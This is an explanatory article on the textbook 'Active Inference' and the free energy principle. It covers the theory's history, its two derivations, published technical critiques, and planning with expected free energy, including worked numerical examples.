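# "Active Inference" (2022), the textbook by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Karl Friston

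## Before 2022: the theory the textbook set out to explain

*Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* (2022) is a textbook by the neuroscientists Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Karl Friston about active inference, the theory that an agent perceives, acts and plans by probabilistic inference under one model of its world, and so keeps its observations unsurprising. Friston, who developed the theory, bases it on the broader claim that systems that persist behave as if they minimise a quantity called variational free energy. He calls this claim the free energy principle. Variational free energy is roughly an upper limit on how improbable a system's observations are. A brain or a computer could feasibly calculate this limit, even though the improbability itself is usually too hard to calculate.

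Active inference also interests people who build or study AI agents, because it gives an agent goals without a separate reward. In reinforcement learning, the usual way to train an agent to act, a designer specifies a numerical reward and the agent learns behaviour that collects more of it. An active inference agent's goals are part of its model, as beliefs about what it will observe, and the same formula leads it to pursue those goals and to seek information. *A neuro-inspired computational framework for AGI* (2026) draws this contrast in a proposal for artificial general intelligence. The textbook is about brains and behaviour, and covers AI mainly as a possible application.

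### From Helmholtz to Friston

The oldest part of the theory dates from the 1860s, when the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as unconscious inference. He thought signals from the retinal nerves could differ only in hue, intensity and position on the retina, yet people see depth, and objects appear to keep their size and colour as distance and lighting change. *Predictions not commands* (2012), a paper on how the brain controls movement, recounts his conclusion that the brain must work backwards from the image to the things that would have caused it. To do that, it needs a model of how things cause images.

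The mathematics came much later, from outside biology. *The phantastic organ* (Friston and Parr, 2026) traces it to two papers from 1955. One introduced predictive coding, a way to compress a signal by transmitting only the part that the receiver could not have predicted. The other, by the physicist Richard Feynman, contained a variational method, which replaces a calculation too large to carry out with a search for the best approximation. Neuroscientists applied predictive coding to the retina in the 1980s and to the visual cortex in the 1990s. The mathematician David Mumford proposed that "higher" cortical areas send "lower" areas a template of what they should be registering, and that the lower areas send back whatever the template failed to predict.

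Feynman's method reached theories of perception through machine learning. In 1995 Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published the Helmholtz machine, a neural network that learns to infer the causes of its input by minimising variational free energy. Helmholtz had introduced a "free energy" into thermodynamics but never connected it with his account of perception. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* (2020) credits the inventors of the Helmholtz machine with making that connection. Around the turn of the century, researchers began to speak of a "Bayesian brain", which combines prior knowledge with sensory evidence according to the rules of probability.

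Friston came to these ideas from brain imaging. *Five Fristonian Formulae* (Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2025), a birthday tribute, follows his career through five equations. It opens with the linear model behind statistical parametric mapping, his technique for separating signal from noise at each point of a brain scan. It then turns to models of how brain regions influence one another, which researchers fit to data by minimising variational free energy, and to a method for tracking a changing signal. Under certain assumptions, the equations of that method reduce to predictive coding, so a tool for analysing brain data had become a hypothesis about how the brain itself works. This history helps explain why the textbook often describes an animal much like a statistician fitting a model.

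In the mid-2000s Friston made variational free energy the basis of a general theory of the brain, which he extended to action. An animal can lower its free energy by revising its beliefs to fit what it senses, or by moving so that what it senses fits its beliefs. The claims made for the theory grew quickly. In his blog post *The lure of free energy* (2013), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz observed that an account of message-passing in the visual cortex had become an explanation of attention, learning, homeostasis and even the possibility of life.

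Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) next applied the theory to decision-making. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* used the mountain-car problem, a standard test in which an underpowered car must first back up one slope to gain the speed to climb the other. Their simulated agent solved it without any notion of reward, value or utility, and they concluded that one could question the need for reinforcement learning altogether. One benchmark can't support so broad a conclusion, since an agent still has to get its expectations from somewhere, and in this theory they serve the function of a reward. *What is value* (2012) made the substitution explicit by replacing the cost functions of standard decision models with prior beliefs.

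The planning models that the textbook teaches took shape a few years later. *Active Inference*, a 2017 article by Friston, FitzGerald, Pezzulo and colleagues, describes an agent that considers several policies, or possible courses of action over several time steps. The agent scores each policy by its expected free energy, which depends on how much information the policy should bring and how well its predicted outcomes match the agent's preferences. The team simulated an animal foraging in a maze and compared the model's internal signals with known brain recordings. They reported similarities to the activity of place cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular spot, and to the way dopamine responses shift from a reward to the cue that predicts it. Neuroscientists already knew about these effects, so the similarities show that the model can accommodate them, which is weaker evidence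 than a successful prediction of something new.

### Why newcomers struggled

By then the literature was known for being hard to understand, and a parody Twitter account made fun of Friston's obscurity. The blog Slate Star Codex quotes a researcher who led a journal club at Columbia University's psychiatry department on a review that Friston had published in 2010. Fifteen brain-imaging researchers, including three statisticians, two physicists, a physical chemist and a nuclear physicist, spent an hour and a half on it and could not make sense of it. The organiser then took the paper to a physicist at Princeton and a neurophysiologist at Stanford, who could not make sense of it either.

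Part of the trouble was inconsistent vocabulary. The blog's author, a psychiatrist, found "free energy" used for at least four things: a term in a Bayesian approximation, the general aim of approximating Bayes well, a psychological drive to reduce uncertainty, and something close to a formal account of homeostasis. Parr and colleagues acknowledge in their second chapter that the literature has described the agent's one objective as minimising surprise, entropy, uncertainty, prediction error or free energy, often without making clear how these relate.

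A reader who tried to check the mathematics by building something also had trouble. This reader, who commented on *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy*, the copy of the same post on the forum LessWrong, had approached Friston after a guest lecture and then spent days working through the papers. The commenter's test case was the multi-armed bandit, the standard problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The commenter found that few of the papers had concrete examples, the notation was inconsistent, the derivations skipped steps, and the papers did not all implement the same model. The commenter came to think of the free energy principle as more a design principle than a specific model.

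Friston's own position is similar. In an interview quoted on the same blog, he compares the free energy principle to Hamilton's principle in physics and says that it cannot be falsified; one can only ask whether a given system conforms to it. Predictive coding, by contrast, is a hypothesis about how brains work, and experiments can provide evidence against it. The papers therefore presented a mathematical principle and a changing family of models, often in the same article, rather than a single testable theory.

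### The textbook and its preface

The book reads in many places like an answer to these complaints. Five chapters on theory give an overview, derive active inference by what the authors call the low road and the high road, describe the forms a model can take, and explain how the theory might work in the brain. Five more on practice start with a recipe for designing a model, then cover worked models in discrete and continuous time, the analysis of experimental data, and a comparison with other theories. One appendix collects the equations, and another annotates a sample of the Matlab code.

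The MIT Press published the textbook in March 2022. Its distributor, Penguin Random House, lists the hardback and e-book as published on 29 March 2022 and a paperback on 5 August 2025. A 312-page open-access edition also came out in 2022, under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone share it unaltered for non-commercial purposes. At the time, Friston was scientific director of the Wellcome Centre for Human Neuroimaging at University College London. The publisher's biographies describe Parr as a postdoctoral scholar at the same centre and a practising clinician, and Pezzulo as a researcher at the National Research Council of Italy in Rome.

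Friston says in the preface that he "did not write much of this book". His co-authors would not let him, he explains, because the plan called for a crisp and clear style that was beyond him. The book is for people who want to simulate and model behaviour, for science or "possibly, artificial intelligence". It leaves the physics of the free energy principle, and most of the philosophy, to other works, because Friston thinks first principles do not get a working scientist very far. Accepting evolution by natural selection, he remarks, does not help him understand why he has two eyes or speaks French. He says the big challenge for a modeller is to find the right generative model for the particular creature or experimental subject.

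The tone towards rival theories has softened since 2009. Friston now writes that he hopes to bring reinforcement learning, decision theory and behavioural psychology into one framework rather than replace them. But active inference sets the terms of that framework. In the opening chapter, Parr and colleagues treat habitual responses to a stimulus as a special case of their own broader family of policies, and a reinforcement learning researcher could fairly object that this takes over their field's ideas.

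### An apple that jumps

*Active Inference* uses a simple example to teach the probability theory that everything else depends on. A person is looking at an object that is either an apple or a frog. She is fairly sure it is an apple, but then it jumps.

The object's identity is a hidden state, x, because she can only infer it. Whether it jumps is the observation, y. Before seeing whether it jumps, she gives the apple a probability of 0.9 and the frog 0.1. This is her prior, P(x). She believes an apple would jump with probability 0.01 and a frog with probability 0.81. This is her likelihood, P(y|x), the probability of an observation given a hidden state. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the joint probability, P(x, y), of each combination of state and observation. Together, these joint probabilities make up her generative model.

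| Hidden state | Prior | Chance of jumping | Prior × chance of jumping | Posterior after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.1 |
| Frog | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.081 | 0.9 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.09 | 1 |

The total of the fourth column, 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09, is the probability that she would see a jump, whatever the object was. Statisticians call this the evidence. Bayes' rule divides each entry in the column by the evidence to give the posterior, P(x|y), which is her belief after the observation. For the frog this is 0.081 / 0.09 = 0.9, up from 0.1 before the jump.

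Surprise, in the book's technical sense, is the negative natural logarithm of the evidence. Here it is −ln 0.09, or about 2.4 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). It measures how badly a model accounts for an observation, so we can use it to compare models. Someone certain from the start that the object was a frog would have given the jump a probability of 0.81 and had a surprise of only 0.2 nats, so hers is the better model for this observation. If the object had sat still, the original person's model would have been better, with a surprise of less than 0.1 nats compared with about 1.7 for hers.

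A separate measure, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, compares two probability distributions and can be used to measure how far the observation moved her beliefs. The KL divergence of Q from P is the average, weighted by Q, of ln Q − ln P. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It generally changes if Q and P swap places, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The divergence of her posterior from her prior is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76 nats. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston call this quantity Bayesian surprise and admit that the name is slightly confusing.

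Surprise can be high even when Bayesian surprise is zero. If a person is certain that she will only ever see apples and the object jumps, her surprise is −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats, nearly twice that of the doubter. Her Bayesian surprise is zero, because no evidence can shift a prior of 1.

The person can do this arithmetic correctly and still be wrong. Parr and colleagues distinguish her generative model from the generative process, the real causal structure that produces her observations and that she cannot see directly. The true cause may not be among the options in her model. If the object were a clockwork toy, Bayes' rule would still give a probability of 0.9 that it was a frog, and that would be the correct answer given the information she had. A good model also doesn't have to copy the process. They cite visual illusions, in which the viewer settles on a simpler explanation than the elaborate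 arrangement some "mischievous psychophysicist" has built.

Surprise in this sense is not a feeling. The psychologist Lars-Gunnar Lundh warns readers about this in his review of the book (2026), and notes that many writers prefer the word "surprisal" to avoid the confusion. Active inference also uses the term in a way that ordinary statistics does not. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston build an organism's needs into its model, so that the model assigns high probability to the observations the organism needs for survival. A fish's model gives a high probability to being in water, so a fish on the deck of a boat is in a very surprising state, regardless of what it feels.

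## The book's two derivations: from Bayesian perception and from physics

Parr and colleagues derive active inference twice. Their "low road", in chapter 2, starts with a brain that has to work out what caused its sensations, and arrives at minimising variational free energy as a practical way to do so. Their "high road", in chapter 3, starts with the physics of things that persist and arrives at minimising the same quantity. They present the low road as explaining how an agent minimises free energy, and the high road as explaining why it has to.

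### The low road: a search in place of a sum

Because the object could only be an apple or a frog, the person watching it could apply Bayes' rule exactly. Real scenes vary in many more ways, and even twenty yes-or-no facts have over a million combinations. She would have to add up the joint probability of every combination to get the evidence, P(y), which Bayes' rule requires. For continuous quantities such as distance, the sum becomes an integral, which may have no exact solution.

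Parr and colleagues therefore turn to the variational method that goes back to Feynman. The agent starts with some approximate belief about the hidden state, Q(x), and adjusts it to bring it as close as possible to the true posterior. To do this it needs a score that it can calculate without already knowing the posterior. Variational free energy is that score:

F = the average, under Q, of ln Q(x) − ln P(x, y)

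The agent has both distributions it needs, since Q is its own belief and P(x, y) is its generative model. It keeps Q simple, for example by treating the hidden states as independent of one another, so that the average is easy to calculate.

F is never lower than surprise. The evidence equals the average, under Q, of the ratio P(x, y)/Q(x). The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so ln P(y) is at least −F. Reversing the signs gives F ≥ −ln P(y). Machine learning researchers call −F the evidence lower bound.

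The book rearranges F into three equivalent forms:

- **Energy minus entropy.** Energy here is the average of −ln P(x, y) under Q, and entropy measures how spread out Q is. A good belief agrees with the model but is no more certain than it needs to be.
- **Complexity minus accuracy.** Complexity is the KL divergence of Q from the prior, and accuracy is the average log probability that Q gives the observation. A good belief explains the observation with as little change of mind as possible.
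- **Divergence plus surprise.** The divergence is that of Q from the true posterior. The agent can't calculate this form directly, but it shows what minimising F achieves.

Parr, Pezzulo and Friston give only the surprise for the apple and frog example, but the same probabilities are enough to work out F. The table shows F, in nats, for four beliefs the person might hold after the jump. Some sums are off by 0.01 because of rounding.

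| Belief that it is a frog | Energy − entropy | Complexity − accuracy | Divergence + surprise | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the prior) | 4.49 − 0.33 | 0 − (−4.17) | 1.76 + 2.41 | 4.17 |
| 50% | 3.61 − 0.69 | 0.51 − (−2.41) | 0.51 + 2.41 | 2.92 |
| 90% (the posterior) | 2.73 − 0.33 | 1.76 − (−0.65) | 0 + 2.41 | 2.41 |
| 100% | 2.51 − 0 | 2.30 − (−0.21) | 0.11 + 2.41 | 2.51 |

If she doesn't change her mind at all, the complexity is zero, but her belief explains the jump very badly. If she becomes certain that it is a frog, her belief explains the jump better than the posterior does, but the added complexity outweighs the improvement. F is lowest at the posterior, where it equals the surprise.

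### From perception to action

Perception cannot lower F below 2.41, because the object has already jumped. To lower the surprise itself, the person has to change what she observes. Parr and colleagues suggest she could look at the nearest apple tree. If the object she sees there sits still, her surprise falls below 0.1 nats.

In ordinary statistics this would be cheating, because researchers are not supposed to pick data that suit their hypothesis. It makes more sense in the book's example of blood sugar. A person's model gives a high probability to being well fed and having plenty of glucose in the blood, but the body registers a low level. Through perception, the person concludes "I am hungry", which closes the gap between Q and the posterior. The low reading is still surprising, and only eating will change it. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston say that the response depends on how confident people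 are in a belief, so they readily revise a weak belief about an apple but act to protect a firm one about their own body.

Like the fish's model, this one has the creature's needs built into it. But the mathematics of perception doesn't explain why a model should give a high probability to being well fed rather than to whatever tends to happen, so that explanation has to come from the high road.

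### The high road: what persisting involves

Parr and colleagues define a living thing by the limited range of states it characteristically occupies. A person, for example, has to keep their body temperature within a few degrees and will die if it stays outside that range for long. The characteristic states are by definition the probable ones, so staying alive means avoiding surprising states.

The argument then needs a line between the creature and everything else. For this the authors use a Markov blanket, a concept that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for networks of variables. A set of variables b is a blanket between internal states μ and external states η if, once we know b, learning η tells us nothing more about μ:

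P(μ, η | b) = P(μ | b) × P(η | b)

In a process without memory, the present is a Markov blanket between the past and the future. The book divides a creature's blanket into sensory states, through which the world affects its internal states, and active states, through which its internal states affect the world. When someone looks at an object, activity in the retina would be a sensory state of the brain's blanket, and the state of the eye muscles would be an active one.

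Random disturbances keep pushing a creature around, but if it persists, the probability of finding it in each state stays the same over time. Physicists call this a steady state. To maintain it, the creature's own motion must, on average, carry it back towards probable states. The book illustrates this with two simulated paths that start from the same point and receive equally strong random kicks. In one, the average motion leads towards less surprising states, and the path stays around a centre. In the other, the average motion is unrelated to surprise, and the path drifts away and doesn't return.

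Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, supply the equations. They describe a system that changes at a rate f(x) plus random noise. At steady state, leaving out a correction term, the average flow is:

f(x) = (R − Γ) ∇S(x)

S(x) is the surprise of state x, and ∇S points in the direction that increases surprise fastest. Γ is the strength of the noise, and the term −Γ∇S moves the system towards more probable states. The term R∇S makes the system circulate among equally surprising states, as might happen in a heartbeat or breathing rhythm.

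The last step is to read this motion as inference. Each state of the blanket has a corresponding average internal state and probability distribution over external states, so each average internal state can be matched to a distribution. Parr and colleagues compare this to two pendulums hanging from one beam, which synchronize until the swing of either one predicts the other's. They treat the matched distribution as the belief Q, and can then describe the internal states as reducing the divergence in F and the active states as reducing the surprise.

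Low surprise is the same as high evidence for a model, so a creature that persists is constantly gathering evidence for the model it embodies. The authors call this "self-evidencing", a term they take from the philosopher Jakob Hohwy. They also use it to explain where preferences come from. A model that merely copied the environment would predict that the creature disperses into it, so the authors say the model needs an "optimism bias" towards the states the creature needs. The biased model can still be accurate, because the steady state already includes the effects of the creature's own actions. A fish is in water nearly all the time, partly because it swims away from the shore.

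### Do the two roads meet?

Both derivations end with the same formula, but F has a different role in each. On the low road, an agent calculates F to improve its beliefs. On the high road, an observer can use F to describe any system that has a blanket and a steady state, whether or not the system calculates anything. Parr and colleagues accept that even a very simple system of this kind minimises free energy, with the divergence always at zero. They suggest that cognitive systems, by contrast, have to work to reduce the divergence. The high road is therefore compatible with brains calculating F as the low road describes, but it isn't evidence that they do.

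The two models also differ. In chapter 2, an agent's model can leave out the true cause of what the agent sees, as with the clockwork toy. In chapter 3, the steady-state distribution of the creature and its surroundings serves as the model, and it is hard to see how that could leave out a real cause. So someone who writes a model by hand for a simulated agent can't claim that physics determines it.

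"Why" is also ambiguous here. The book often describes minimising surprise as if it were an instruction that organisms must follow. But Friston and colleagues say that the free energy principle reverses the usual question of biology, from what things must do in order to exist to what they must do if they exist. They call the principle "(almost) tautological". A fish that jumps onto the deck of a boat breaks no law of physics, but it is no longer a good example of something that persists.

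An almost tautological argument can still contain mistakes, and it applies only to systems that meet its conditions. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), the engineer Bert de Vries says that persisting systems can be described as minimising free energy "under suitable assumptions", and most of the technical dispute is about those assumptions.

### Objections to the physics

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, checked the version of the argument that Friston published in 2013. They found that the literature used two different definitions of a Markov blanket. Under the first, internal and external states do not directly affect each other's motion. Under the second, they are statistically independent once we know the blanket's state. Using simple linear systems with random noise, they gave one example that meets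 only the first definition and one that meets only the second.

Biehl and colleagues also tested the central result of the 2013 paper, the "free energy lemma", according to which there is always a belief, encoded by the internal states alone, whose free energy the system's flow reduces. They found a counterexample even among systems that satisfy both definitions of a blanket. Under an extra condition that some later papers had adopted, sensory states could no longer affect internal states directly, so it was doubtful that they should be called "sensory".

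In their reply, *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) accepted some of these points but said that none undermined the principle. They wrote that it applies only to systems that meet both definitions and lack certain circulating flows across the blanket. They conceded that early versions had not made clear that the blanket must come from sparse influences between states, and called much of the criticism "completely understandable" given that omission. This is a reasonable defence, but it narrows the principle's scope from "anything that persists" to things that persist and have the right pattern of flows.

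In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examined whether the simplest candidate systems, which are linear, noisy and weakly coupled, have that pattern. They found that the conditions held only when the agent and its environment influenced each other in a fully symmetric way. Living things generally lack this symmetry, because an animal's senses and muscles connect it to the world in quite different ways.

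Their other objection would matter even for systems that qualify. The high road describes the flow for a given state of the blanket, averaged over many possible histories, but an animal has only one history, which affects what it does next. Aguilera and colleagues give a two-variable example in which the real system spirals in towards a resting point while the average flow points away from it. In their weakly coupled systems, the average flow matched the change in the most likely external state only if there was no noise and the agent observed its environment without affecting it, which would be a problem for a theory of action. They compare this to evolution, where you can predict little about what one animal will do next from knowing that its population tends to maximise its fitness.

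Two replies to the critique appeared shortly after the textbook came out. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, argued that the critics had misread how surprise and free energy relate, especially their gradients and minima, but said the critique had improved everyone's understanding of the theory. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, conceded more, accepting that the derivations were largely correct. He agreed that a version of the principle based on states does not suit certain simple systems, and conjectured that a version based on whole paths through time would avoid the problem.

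Friston's collaborators have since moved in that direction. In his doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, Da Costa (2023) writes that the proper way to separate a thing from its surroundings is a blanket over paths. The textbook's version of the argument needs a blanket over states. According to what Da Costa calls the sparse coupling conjecture, a blanket over paths also produces one over states in systems that are sufficiently large and nonlinear, but mathematicians have so far proved only parts of this conjecture. Chapter 3 therefore teaches a form of the argument that its supporters now treat as a special case.

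None of this affects the low road. Biehl and colleagues say their results do not apply to approaches that assume a free-energy-minimising agent from the start, as most of the simulations in the second half of the book do. If the high road fails, these models lose the support of the claim that every living thing must minimise free energy. Aguilera and colleagues note that such models have drawn much of their "intellectual and rhetorical support" from the free energy principle.

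### Hamilton's principle and the choice of model

In Chapter 3, Parr and colleagues also draw on Hamilton's principle from classical mechanics. It identifies the path a body takes by its "action", which is the difference between kinetic and potential energy added up over time. The actual path is usually the one with the least action. Parr and colleagues call the relation to active inference an analogy in some places, but in others they describe optimal behaviour as "the Hamiltonian principle of least Action applied to behavior".

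Radomski and Dołęga (2024), in *Forced Friends*, quote that phrase and object to it. They argue that Hamilton's principle covers only systems whose total energy stays constant, while organisms constantly take in energy and lose it as heat. On this argument, the free energy principle cannot both apply to organisms and be equivalent to Hamilton's principle. Physicists can extend Hamilton's principle to some forms of friction, but they have no general method for doing so. Radomski and Dołęga conclude that the two principles are only analogous.

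Friston and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining the action of a path as its negative log probability. The path of least action is then the one a system takes when the noise happens to be zero. This works for systems that lose energy. But it describes the most probable path of a noisy system, and although it has the same mathematical form as Hamilton's principle, it is a different law, which is roughly what Radomski and Dołęga say.

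More broadly, their paper argues that the free energy principle does not limit which variables a modeller can count as the system's states. They examine a model of how cells arrange themselves into tissue, in which researchers had to average over a group of cells to get behaviour that fitted a least-action principle. If the cells in one group do not behave as required, the modeller can choose a larger group that does. The fact that a model minimises free energy is therefore weak evidence that the cells do.

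### Beck and Ramstead: a derivation without a steady state

The same freedom applies to Markov blankets. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, say that a blanket marks only one possible way to divide a system in two, rather than a real boundary such as a cell membrane. Citing a critique by Bruineberg and colleagues, they point out that every microscopic element has a blanket at every moment, so having one can't be what makes something a thing. Researchers have usually also required the blanket to stay in place, but this excludes a flame, which moves through its fuel, and counts any arbitrary stretch of an unlit fuse as a thing.

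This is a notable concession, because Ramstead supports the theory and co-wrote one of the replies to Aguilera's team. He and Beck also say that systems whose parts influence each other in the right way generally do not have a blanket in their steady state, which agrees with half of what Biehl's team showed five years earlier.

Their alternative starts from maximum caliber, a principle of the physicist E. T. Jaynes for reasoning about paths. One begins with a prior probability p for every path a system could take, and adds a few facts that must hold on average. Then one chooses the distribution q that satisfies those facts while departing as little as possible from p, as measured by KL divergence. The answer has the form:

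q(path) = p(path) × exp(−∫ λ(t) f dt) / Z

Here f is the constrained quantity, λ(t) measures how strongly the constraint acts at each moment, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Beck and Ramstead put the constraints on the blanket, so that the statistics of an object's boundary define what kind of object it is. They identify free energy with −ln Z.

For a flame burning along a fuse, the boundary is the point between burnt and unburnt material, and the constraint is that this point must be at the ignition temperature. Adding this constraint to the ordinary equation for heat flow gives a source of heat that travels with the boundary. Neither the boundary nor the flame has to be at a steady state, so the derivation covers cases that the textbook's version leaves out.

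The derivation still requires a prior description of the physics, and someone has to specify the boundary. To find boundaries from data, Beck and Ramstead built an algorithm that looks for the division with the simplest overall dynamics. It correctly labelled the parts of a Newton's cradle, a burning fuse and a simulated cell, among other examples. But they also want its divisions to agree largely with human intuition, so the method doesn't settle whether the boundaries are in the world or in our descriptions of it.

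Their free energy is also not obviously the same quantity as the one from the low road. The F in the apple-and-frog example is calculated for one belief and one observation, while −ln Z is a property of a whole distribution over paths. A flame meets their definition of an object, but showing that anything inside it amounts to a belief would take a further argument.

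## Generative models and planning in the book, and later work on its planning formula

Anyone who wants to simulate an agent still has to write its generative model by hand, whether or not the high road argument holds up. Parr and colleagues teach discrete-time models for decisions, such as which way to turn in a maze, and continuous-time models for bodily movement.

### Two kinds of model

The book's discrete models are partially observed Markov decision processes (POMDPs). At each step the world is in one of several hidden states, and the next state depends on the current state and on what the agent does.

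One of the book's stories fits this form. A man wants an espresso in a town with two good cafés, one open from Monday to Friday and the other only at weekends. He doesn't know what day it is, but he could look at a calendar. A modeller might write his situation like this:

| Part of the model | What it contains | In the espresso story |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (A) | Probability of each observation in each state | The calendar shows the right day |
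| Transitions (B) | Probability of each next state, given the action | Walking changes where he is, but not the day |
| Preferences (C) | Prior probability of each observation, high for the ones he wants | An espresso is far more probable than a locked door |
| Initial beliefs (D) | Probability of each state at the start | 5/7 weekday, 2/7 weekend |
| Habits (E) | A bias towards some policies, whatever they should bring | He usually walks to the weekday café |

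In continuous models, the hidden states are quantities such as the angle of an elbow, and the model tracks their position, velocity, acceleration and higher-order rates of change. To bend its elbow, the agent predicts the signals its biceps and triceps would send if the elbow were bending, and reflexes move the arm until the real signals match the prediction. Meanwhile, the agent has to give the real signals less weight, because otherwise it would infer from them that the arm is still. A modeller can also combine discrete and continuous models, so that a discrete model picks a target for the eyes and a continuous one moves them.

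Chapter 6 gives a recipe for building a model. The modeller decides which system to study and where its boundary lies, chooses discrete or continuous time, fills in the variables and probabilities, and then writes the generative process that supplies the observations. A generic algorithm then does the inference. The variables and probabilities require the most judgement, because the mathematics doesn't determine values such as how much the man wants his coffee.

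### Scoring a policy

An agent can't calculate variational free energy for observations it hasn't had yet, so planning needs a second score, the expected free energy G. For each policy, the agent uses its transitions to predict the states that would follow and its likelihood to predict the observations. It scores those predictions by G, adding up over the time steps. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

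P(policy) = exp(−G) / (the sum of exp(−G) over all policies)

These are prior beliefs about what the agent is going to do, which it updates as observations arrive and fulfils by acting. Parr and colleagues split G in two equivalent ways:

G = −(epistemic value) − (pragmatic value)

G = risk + ambiguity

Epistemic value is how much the agent expects the observations to change its beliefs, measured as a KL divergence. Pragmatic value is the average log probability of the predicted observations under its preferences. Risk is the KL divergence of the predicted observations from the preferred ones, and ambiguity is how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the state.

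Suppose the world is in one of two equally likely states, and the agent can either "look" or take a "sure thing". Looking gives outcome 1 or outcome 2, and the outcome matches the state 90% of the time. The sure thing always gives outcome 1, so it reveals nothing about the state. The table gives the scores in nats, first for an agent with flat preferences and then for one whose preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to outcome 1 and 0.1 to outcome 2.

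| Preferences | Policy | Epistemic value | Pragmatic value | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Look | 0.368 | −0.693 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Flat | Sure thing | 0 | −0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | Look | 0.368 | −1.204 | 0.511 | 0.325 | 0.836 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | Sure thing | 0 | −0.105 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |

With flat preferences, the pragmatic values are equal, so the agent chooses the option that offers more information and looks. With the stronger preferences, it takes the certain option. It switches when the preference for outcome 1 reaches about 0.68. The modeller therefore sets the balance between exploration and exploitation by choosing how strong the preferences are. Parr and colleagues call this balance automatic, and the agent does not need an extra rule to produce it.

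The formula gives looking a probability of only 59% in the first case. Many models multiply G by a confidence parameter, and a value of 4 would raise the probability to 81%. Parr and colleagues propose that dopamine signals this confidence in policies. They also match perception to activity at synapses, learning to changes in synaptic strength, and confidence in sensory predictions to the gain of neurons that signal prediction errors. Experimenters can test these proposals, but every prediction depends on a particular generative model, so a test might fail because the model is wrong rather than the theory.

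The espresso story shows why a planner often has to gather information first. The man should check the calendar, which has epistemic value, and then walk to the right café, which has pragmatic value. But the basic scheme treats a policy as a fixed sequence of actions. "Calendar, then weekday café" finds the café open five times in seven, no more often than walking straight there. "Calendar, then whichever café is open" always works, but its second step depends on what the calendar shows. A planner with fixed sequences may still get the coffee if epistemic value leads it to check the calendar and it then plans again. However, its score for checking the calendar doesn't include the benefit of being able to choose the right café afterward.

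### Preferences in place of rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent typically learns a value for each state by trial and error, based on how much reward tends to follow and how soon. It then heads for high-value states. Parr and colleagues use preferences in place of these values. They argue that this builds uncertainty into every decision and makes it easier to model behaviour that passes through a series of states rather than settling in one.

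Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) point out in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* that a preference can be read as an exponentiated reward. Preferred probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 then correspond to a difference in reward of about 2.2, and pragmatic value is expected reward plus a constant. Expected free energy (G) also includes the value of information. Doubling every reward would therefore make an active inference agent give less weight to information relative to reward, whereas it would not change what a pure reward maximiser does.

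Parr and colleagues also show that dropping terms from G gives quantities used in existing methods. Without preferences, G becomes a measure of curiosity that researchers use to model attention and learning. Without the ambiguity term, it becomes the quantity minimized in KL control, a method from control theory.

Parr, Pezzulo and Friston are less fair to rival methods in their espresso example, where they say that a method without epistemic value can only choose at random. But a reward maximiser that plans over its own future beliefs would also check the calendar, because knowing the day improves its chance of getting a coffee. An active inference agent differs in that it values information even when it will never use it.

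### The dark room

A well-known objection is that a creature that minimises surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. One of the book's two replies is that a creature's needs are built into its model, so getting hungry in the room would be surprising.

The other reply is that creatures that plan also seek information. In the worked example, the sure option amounts to a small dark room, because it always gives the same observation and leaves nothing to learn. The agent with flat preferences avoids it. Parr and colleagues add that people often accept more surprise now to have less later, for example when they build something new.

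The reply about needs defeats the objection as stated, but someone must specify a creature's preferences before the theory can predict whether it will leave the room. A creature whose model included a preference for darkness would stay. The reply about information covers only creatures that plan, since the book says that simpler ones "always live in the present". It also assumes that there is a principled reason to include epistemic value in G.

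### Does G follow from minimising free energy?

Parr, Pezzulo and Friston argue for G on grounds of consistency. An agent that minimises free energy must have a prior belief about which policy it will follow, and the consistent belief is that it will continue to minimise free energy.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, questioned whether G is the free energy of the future. They argued that the natural extension should compare the agent's beliefs after an observation with its model, as variational free energy does, and should never be lower than expected surprise. They derived a quantity that meets both conditions and set it beside G:

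Free energy of the future = the average of ln Q(x | o) − ln P(o, x)

G = the average of ln Q(x | policy) − ln P(o, x)

Both averages are taken over the states x and observations o that the agent predicts under the policy, and P includes its preferences. The lines differ only in that the first uses the agent's belief after the observation and the second uses its belief before. G therefore equals the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain. The drive to explore comes from subtracting the information gain, not from extending free energy into the future.

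In the worked example with flat preferences, adding the 0.368 nats back raises the score for looking to 0.693, the same as for the sure option, so the agent has no reason to look. Millidge and colleagues say that the free energy of the future discourages exploration, though in this example it neither encourages nor discourages it. They also show that when inference is accurate, G lies below expected surprise instead of above it, so lowering G doesn't guarantee lower surprise.

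The textbook, published later, discusses the change of sign and explains it by saying that the agent is averaging over observations it has not yet made. But the free energy of the future averages over the same observations and keeps the original sign, so this can't be the whole explanation.

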